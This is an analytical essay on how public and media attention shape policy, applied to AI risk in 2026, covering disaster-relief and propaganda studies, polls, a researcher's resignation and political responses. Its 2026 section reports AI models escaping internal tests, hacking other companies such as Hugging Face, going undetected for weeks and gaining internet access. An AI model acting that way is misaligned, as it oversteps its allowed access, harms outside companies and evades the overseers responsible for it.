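In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. The same day, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and American television news covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. The US ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days after it struck, and its victims received American relief, while the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

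In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more help, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would not show whether coverage itself leads to more help. They instead looked for things that affect coverage but are unrelated to how badly people need help. Two examples are the Olympics and the amount of time the evening news gives to its top three stories, which is high when there is a lot of other news.

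About 10% of the disasters made the news and about 20% received relief. In the 40 days after a disaster, an average of 2.4 extra minutes a day on the top three stories lowered the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chances fell by about 5 and 6 points. If other news affects relief only by crowding out coverage, we can estimate the effect of coverage by dividing one change by the other:

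effect of coverage on relief = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

On this estimate, a news story raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The same calculation for the Olympics gives 120 points, which is impossible and shows how imprecise these figures are. Eisensee and Strömberg got 68 points, with a margin of error of roughly 50, when they combined both measures and adjusted for the number of people each disaster killed or affected.

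That estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. A huge earthquake gets relief whatever else is on television. Across all disasters, the average effect is probably no more than 16 points. The big events themselves might also have distracted officials. When the researchers removed the busiest third of each year to check this, the effect on relief was at least as large.

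This is good evidence that attention can change what a government does, but the study doesn't show whether the public caused the change. Viewers may have contacted their representatives, but officials may also have wanted good publicity or assumed from the coverage that voters cared. If officials respond to the news itself, coverage of an AI accident could affect policy even if Ruth never sees it.

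Disaster relief is also unusually easy to get from a government. Until 2002, an ambassador who declared a disaster could immediately allocate up to $25,000, and few people lobby against helping flood victims. A law that slowed AI companies would cost them far more, and they would fight it. News coverage may sway a small decision that few people oppose but have little effect on a large one that powerful companies oppose.

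### Distraction on purpose

The Chinese government appears to distract people deliberately, whereas the Olympics distract them from disasters by accident. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyzed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southeastern China. The emails contained 43,757 social media posts that government employees had written while posing as ordinary citizens.

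The researchers read a random sample of 200 such posts and found none that argued with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had mostly assumed that they did. About 80% of all the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and praise for revolutionary heroes. The posts came in bursts. Right after riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the district's workers produced about 1,100 posts, many about local economic development and the president's "China Dream" slogan. Accounts elsewhere in China that the researchers identified as probably belonging to the same program posted similar material.

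The researchers estimated that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year. They scaled up from the district to its province and then to the country, based on the number of internet users. But the calculation uses about 20 million users for the province in one step and 14.7 million in the next. With 20 million in both, the total would be about 328 million. Either total is very large, though the researchers estimated that only about one in 178 posts on commercial sites is fabricated.

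The timing and content are fairly good evidence that the government wanted to change the subject. The emails also told workers to guide public opinion during "emergency events", the officials' term for incidents that could draw crowds. But workers may have had other reasons for the cheerleading. They had to report their posts to the propaganda office, and a patriotic slogan is quick to write and unlikely to get anyone into trouble.

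The study by King and colleagues suggests that officials with a strong interest in preventing protests thought it was worth managing what people paid attention to, even when they didn't try to change people's opinions. The researchers say they couldn't measure how distracting or effective the posts were, so the study doesn't show that a flood of cheerful posts keeps people from acting. It is even weaker evidence about AI slop, whose makers mostly want views.

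### Telling people about the risk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after the event.

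The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies faced little outside interference. People chose from seven ranges. The average answer rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The median moved a whole range, from 40% to 60% up to 60% to 80%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

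People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten people who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits the idea that information matters most to people who have little of it, but both groups are tiny.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, so it was very unlike the general public. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the changes lasted. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave or skip the second. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and the other was his interviewer.

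The survey also provides little evidence about whether people will act. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. Agreeing takes no effort, and no survey question involved supporting a particular law, giving money or contacting a legislator.

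Knowing more about AI may not directly increase support for regulating it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which survey answers help predict others, directly or through other answers. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of European Union rules, but interest and information-seeking didn't directly predict support for regulation. People's views on whether the existing rules went far enough mattered more. Someone can know a lot about the rules and still think they are sufficient.

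That survey didn't randomly assign people to receive information, so it can't show what effect informing them would have. Randomized experiments on other subjects suggest that information can change opinions. In the British chatbot experiments, the models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. But the German newspaper readers who took a quiz on AI pictures became more worried about misinformation without reading more about AI afterward. To test the last step of the claim, researchers would have to inform a randomly chosen group about AI's abilities, likely pace or risks, then check months later whether they had done anything differently.

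### Three views of what holds the public back

Lovely and Shumer both treat lack of awareness as the main obstacle. In their view, people would protect themselves and demand protection if they understood what was coming. The disaster study supports part of this view, since governments helped more when the news covered a disaster. So does the Harvard event, where newcomers were the most likely to change their minds. People also cannot prepare for a danger they have never heard of. The view is weaker on whether people act once they know about a danger, since the students in the smoky room knew about fire and many still did not report the smoke.

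Others think the public is already worried but lacks the power or organization to do much about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters and AI experts favored regulating AI. In that study, voters thought risks to society as a whole were more likely and more serious than experts did. If so, teaching voters what experts know might not make them more worried.

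Worried people may still fail to act because each has too little to gain from acting alone. Suppose a rule would cost one company $500 million but be worth $100 to each of 10 million people, or $1 billion in total. No individual would spend more than $100 fighting for it, and most would spend nothing, since one person's effort is unlikely to change the outcome. The company could sensibly spend millions fighting against it. An organization that pools small contributions could therefore help the public far more than another article explaining the danger. This argument is less convincing if the worry is shallow, since someone who tells a pollster that AI should be regulated may never think about it again.

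A third view is that companies and officials will decide whether to build superintelligence regardless of what the public thinks. Mitchell Porter defended this view on the forum LessWrong, in an exchange under *Daniel Jacobson's Shortform* (2025). He expects a corporate board to approve the training run that produces superintelligence, or a national security committee to forbid it, and the public may know about this or be mostly oblivious. He compares superintelligence to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, which most people haven't taken seriously in the 60 years it has been around. The only exception he sees is an extremely successful mass movement against the technology.

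Jacobson replied that the comparison is unfair because cryonics affects only people who seek it out, while AI will change everyone's life in ways they can't ignore. He thought the public was already noticing that AI was getting smarter, though not how fast or how far it might go. That is a good reply to the prediction that people won't notice, but Porter's main point was that their opinions wouldn't matter.

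There is some evidence against that point too. Peters and Hogwood found that American government activity peaked during or just after periods of public concern. Even the Chinese government, which doesn't have to win competitive elections, worked hard to influence what people discussed online. It probably wouldn't have done so if public attention made no difference. But none of this evidence involves the kind of decision Porter had in mind, which a few people could make quickly and in secret.

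Each view may be right about different decisions. Residents can learn about a planned data center before anyone builds it, and local officials usually have to approve it, so residents who care can stop it. A national law takes months or years to pass, which gives voters time to get involved but also gives companies time to lobby. A company can start a training run or use a new model internally without telling anyone, so public opinion affects those decisions only if it has already led to a law, an inspector or a fear of being caught. The surge of public attention in autumn 2026 is a better test of these views than any survey, because people had a chance to act.

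### Responding badly

A public that pays attention can still push for the wrong things. According to a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021), American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though $1 of preparedness is worth about $15 in reduced future damage by the study's estimate. This gives politicians a reason to wait for the disaster. Waiting would be especially bad if the disaster were losing control of an AI system, because there might be no way to repair the damage.

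News coverage can also direct attention to the wrong dangers. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a drought must kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. Volcanoes are sudden and easy to film. Among AI risks, a fake video of a politician is much easier to show on television than a model speeding up research inside a company. An alarmed public might therefore get strict rules on fake videos and none on internal deployment. Those rules could be worth having, since fake videos do cause harm, but legislators might then feel they had dealt with AI.

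People can also become too frightened. Chilson and Frazier worried that Shumer's comparison with the pandemic would lead to restrictions that did more harm than good. The Harvard results give some reason to take that concern seriously, whatever the true risk is. Before the event, newcomers and self-described experts gave similar estimates of the danger. Afterward, people who knew less tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have moved closer to the truth, or they may have been swayed by one persuasive speaker because they knew too little to argue back.

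## How public attention to AI risk changed in 2026

In April 2026 many Americans were already afraid of AI, but hardly anyone in Congress expected it to matter in an election. Chapman University surveyed 1,221 adults that month. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, the third most common fear in the survey, and 49.7% that it would harm the economy, the seventh. The article reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time, but the researchers had not asked specifically about AI in earlier years.

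Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in the same month put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living.

### From a restricted model to a resignation

Also in April, the public learned of Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking ability. The danger became more concrete in July. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that models from both companies had escaped internal tests and hacked other companies. One was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. At first neither OpenAI nor the company its agents had hacked knew what had happened, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The newsletter Interconnects, drawing on OpenAI's review, reported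 that the misbehavior had developed over months and that OpenAI sometimes took weeks to discover a hack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases, disclosed between July 30 and September 9, in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents. In August OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra and tightened security around the model, according to The Rundown AI.

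In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there, and before that at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote on X that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and his admission that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

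Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction and that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. But the line about everyone dying was the one that spread. Somebody like Ruth who saw only that line might have become afraid of the chatbot on her phone without learning what it can do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. The September 15 issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) mentioned the resignation in its title and the new model in its subtitle.

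OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

### The size of the surge

Coxon's post received more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier posts by people who had resigned over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 received 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 received about 1 million in two days.

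Lichtenberg treats the views as coming from more than 100 million accounts, which is probably too many. Coxon's warning can also be usefully compared with earlier AI warnings, not just with resignations. Shumer's essay had more than 80 million views in February, so Coxon's wasn't the first AI warning of the year to reach an audience that large. The political reaction was a clearer break with the past. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and two British politicians had called for a treaty on superintelligence and a ban on out-of-control AI development.

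In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported. Some may have exaggerated to seem informed, or counted glancing at a headline as following the news. Even if a third of that 69% did so, nearly half of American adults had followed the story, far more than run coding agents or read METR's reports.

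### Opinion before and after

Polls found surprisingly little change in some opinions about AI and a clear change in others. If most people had been calm only because nobody had told them about the risks, September should have changed their minds. The figures below come from Pew's February survey, an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *對AI疑慮升高？*, The Straits Times, and Saad's (2026) Gallup survey of workers, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.

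| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly, or developing too fast | 63% (Pew, February 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, October 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (Reuters/Ipsos, August 2026) | 39% (Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026) |
| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future | roughly the same (Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025) | 62% of voters (Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026) |
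| The government shouldn't use AI to choose military targets | 49% (Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025) | 57% of voters (Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026) |
| Technology could make my job obsolete | 20% of workers (Gallup, 2025) | 27% of workers (Gallup, 2026) |

The two polls in the first row are hard to compare, so their similar results don't prove that opinion stayed the same. In Pew's February survey, 16% weren't sure. In AP-NORC's October poll, the three answers ("too fast", "about right" and "too slow") add up to 99%, so almost everyone picked one. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" in Pew's survey (63 ÷ 84) and 65% said "too fast" in AP-NORC's, which would suggest that concern fell between February and October. A likelier explanation is that many people who would have told Pew they weren't sure chose "about right" when AP-NORC asked. That difference could easily hide a small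 rise or fall in concern.

The question about humanity's future is better evidence because the same pollster asked about it both times. About the same share of voters thought AI could get out of control in October 2026 as in August 2025, even though AI models had broken into real companies and insiders had warned of extinction on television in between. The result is also close to that of a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, in which 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023), so most people already thought that what Coxon told them was possible.

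The three-point rise in the second row could be due to chance. If the August sample was about as large as September's, two such polls would often differ by three points even if nobody had changed their mind.

The larger changes were about jobs and war. Gallup published its result on jobs within a week of Coxon's resignation, so his warning is unlikely to explain much of a rise over a whole year. The war in Iran began after the first poll on military targets and before the second, which may have made the question feel less hypothetical.

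Groups can also move apart while the national figure stays steady. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If liberals are 30% of adults, their change alone would raise the national figure by about six points, which fits poorly with the flat Reuters/Ipsos result. The difference may lie in the questions, since someone can think for years that AI might get out of control before starting to worry about it.

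Yes-or-no questions also miss changes in degree, such as when someone goes from slightly worried in August to very worried in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports signs of this kind of change. In its poll of September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

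### "Stop", "pause" and "slow down"

Support for restraint depended heavily on how pollsters described it. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults from September 16 to 18, about a week after the resignation. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted development to slow down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended two days later, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad.

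In a Politico poll of 2,064 Americans from September 13 to 15, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Campaigners could truthfully say that these polls show support for a pause, and AI companies that CBS's polling shows opposition to a ban.

CBS also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Anthropic's survey of late 2025 had also found that fewer people worried about rogue AI than about criminal use of AI. But Anthropic used a checklist, which tends to give lower figures than asking about each danger directly, so the two surveys can't show how much the worry grew.

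### Worry and votes

It is harder to tell how important AI is to the public than what people think of it. In July, voters most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about the economy, and many mentioned prices, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026). GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reported that the economy and the government were the main concerns when Gallup asked Americans in August to name the country's top problem.

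The September surge didn't make AI voters' top priority. In a Gallup survey of 1,057 registered voters from October 1 to 19, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, 50% called the economy extremely important to their vote, compared with 50% for healthcare, 47% for the war and 40% for immigration.

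In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 84% of voters considered AI a threat to American workers, compared with 60% for illegal immigration. But people can worry about an issue without basing their vote on it. Immigration has decided many Americans' votes for years, and few politicians would have said the same of AI.

Attention to AI certainly rose in September, while the belief that it could endanger humanity changed little. Interest from politicians is indirect evidence that AI also rose relative to other issues, but this is less certain. The April figure of 6% measured what congressional staff thought about voters, and no voter poll included the same ranking question in both April and October.

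### What politicians said and what they enacted

Companies spent heavily on AI politics well before Coxon resigned. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $15 million on messages about Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, according to WYSU (2026). The groups tied to OpenAI's investors opposed him, and those backed by Anthropic supported him. Bores lost in June by a few thousand votes.

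Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). But his rival Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the state AI safety law that the ads criticized. Because at least two candidates wanted to regulate AI, the primary is weak evidence of whether voters preferred a candidate who did.

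After the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. Around the end of September, Trump announced that six companies had agreed to safety principles, including work with independent auditors. The agreement was voluntary and included no consequences for companies that didn't comply. According to Reuters, Congress had failed to agree on AI legislation by early October, and lawmakers were expected to be away until after the election.

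The most concrete restrictions were on data centers, which people could oppose without knowing what a frontier model could do. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year, according to figures quoted by Lichtenberg. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict data centers.

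In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The Center for AI Safety reported in a headline that the midterms had favored candidates who backed AI regulation. But voters were also unhappy about living costs and the war, so many of these candidates might have won without mentioning AI. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well.

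Transformer nevertheless wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Both are forecasts about a Congress that meets in January 2027. Politicians can also respond to an issue that decided few votes in one election because they expect it to decide more in the next.

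Britain's response was also mostly a statement of intent. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight and disclosure. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The committee may last, since Peters and Hogwood found that government activity on an issue usually stays above its old level after public concern peaks.

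### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Coxon spoke to a public already angry about data centers. Several polling organizations found that most people came to oppose data centers in February and March. By September, more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby. Data centers weren't yet a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, so he had to persuade people with his argument alone.

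According to Interconnects, people had tried for years before 2026 to alarm the public about AI, with little success, until the hacking incidents and AI's results in mathematics made the public more receptive. The newsletter also attributes the reach of Coxon's post to media planning and luck. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and Joe Rogan's popular podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo the same day. The writer suspects that Coxon had also asked safety groups to help spread the post, but doubts that anyone expected it to go so far.

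Shumer's success complicates both accounts. His essay spread very widely in February, before the hacking disclosures and just as opinion on data centers was turning. Sharma's resignation that same month, with a warning much closer to Coxon's, got about 1 million views. If the state of public opinion were the main cause, the two should have reached audiences closer in size. How a message is written, who shares it first and the day's other news probably matter a great deal.

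Lichtenberg also considers an information cascade, in which people copy one another instead of relying on their own judgment. Suppose people say in turn whether a technology is dangerous, and each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. If the first two both say "dangerous", a third person whose clue points to "safe" has two clues against one, so she says "dangerous" too. Everyone after her reasons the same way. If the technology is actually safe, the first two will both be wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and a thousand people may then agree because of two bad clues. A cascade can spread a true warning just as easily, so Coxon's huge audience is no evidence of whether he was right.

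The polls suggest that any cascade affected what people talked about more than what they believed. A cascade of belief should have raised the 62%. Yudkowsky's explanation of the smoke-filled room fits somewhat better. Many people had already told pollsters privately that AI might threaten humanity, and after September it was less embarrassing to say so in public. This would explain why senators' language changed faster than voters' opinions. It doesn't show that the senators had privately believed it all along, since they may have joined a popular cause for political gain.

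### How much depended on someone choosing to speak

Nearly everything the public learned in 2026 about the newest models came first from companies or insiders who chose to disclose it. Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That makes him more credible, but few people would give up their shares as he did. Others may stay and say nothing, or describe their fears more mildly in public than in private, as Coxon said many executives did.

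The public might have learned of the hacking cases even if OpenAI had said nothing, because the models had entered other companies' systems and those companies had their own reasons to investigate and tell people. If a model had misbehaved entirely inside OpenAI, no outside victim could have come forward. The incidents the public hears about therefore probably underrepresent those that stay inside an AI company. METR's November report shows the same problem, since Anthropic could redact much of the evidence.

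Disclosure doesn't always have to be voluntary. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to describe their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, before selling shares to the public. But investors and the public need different information. A prospectus can warn that AI might cause a catastrophe without giving outsiders any way to judge how likely that is.

Critics distrusted the insiders who did speak, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating their products' power to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's lost shares are good evidence against a financial motive in his case, but they don't address the objection in Interconnects that staff at these companies live in an intense culture that distorts their judgment.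 The newsletter's author considers extinction too unlikely to discuss and thinks that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure deserve much more attention. Because insiders chose to emphasize extinction, the public heard more about it than about any other AI danger, although it is the one experts disagree about most.

### What generated media did

The events of September contradict the strong version of the displacement argument, which holds that slop makes it impossible for a warning about AI to get through. A text post by a previously little-known researcher reached an enormous audience through the feed on X when feeds contained more generated media than ever. Newspapers, television and a podcast then carried it to people who don't use X. Slop could still have kept people from noticing quieter news, such as the hacking disclosures in July, but nobody has measured this.

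Doubts about the post's authenticity also seem to have done little damage. Some critics questioned Coxon personally and examined details of his account. But the post would have been difficult to dismiss as a fake, because Hubinger and other research colleagues confirmed under their own names that he was describing real views inside the companies.

Generated text helped spread the news. Lichtenberg's article discloses that Fortune's journalists used generative AI for research and that an editor checked the facts. The Straits Times put an AI-generated summary above its report on the September poll, and the summary contained a small mistake. It described the 39% who saw AI as harmful to society as the highest share "since March", which suggests that the share had been higher in March. Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, and 39% was the highest share so far. A reader who saw only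 the summary would still have learned the main findings.

### Beyond the United States

Politico's poll covered five other countries, with more than 2,000 people in each. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% of people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll took place within a week of Coxon's resignation. Without an earlier poll that asked the same questions, nobody can tell how much of this worry was new, but YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had risen in Britain.

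All six countries are rich democracies where people can read foreign news and vote out their governments. A surge like September's might look very different in a country where the state controls the press, or where most people see AI mainly as a way to get a teacher. Even in the United States, 2026 was an unusual year, with an unpopular war and an election in which both parties were looking for issues to campaign on.

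The events of 2026 showed that the public can notice AI risk. One year is too little evidence to tell how often people will notice, or whether they will notice in time, because a warning about the next danger might do as badly as Sharma's. Coxon's post and Burnham's speech were less than three months apart. In Downs' cycle, people lose interest only after they learn what they would have to give up for a solution, and by early December no national government had yet asked them to give anything up.
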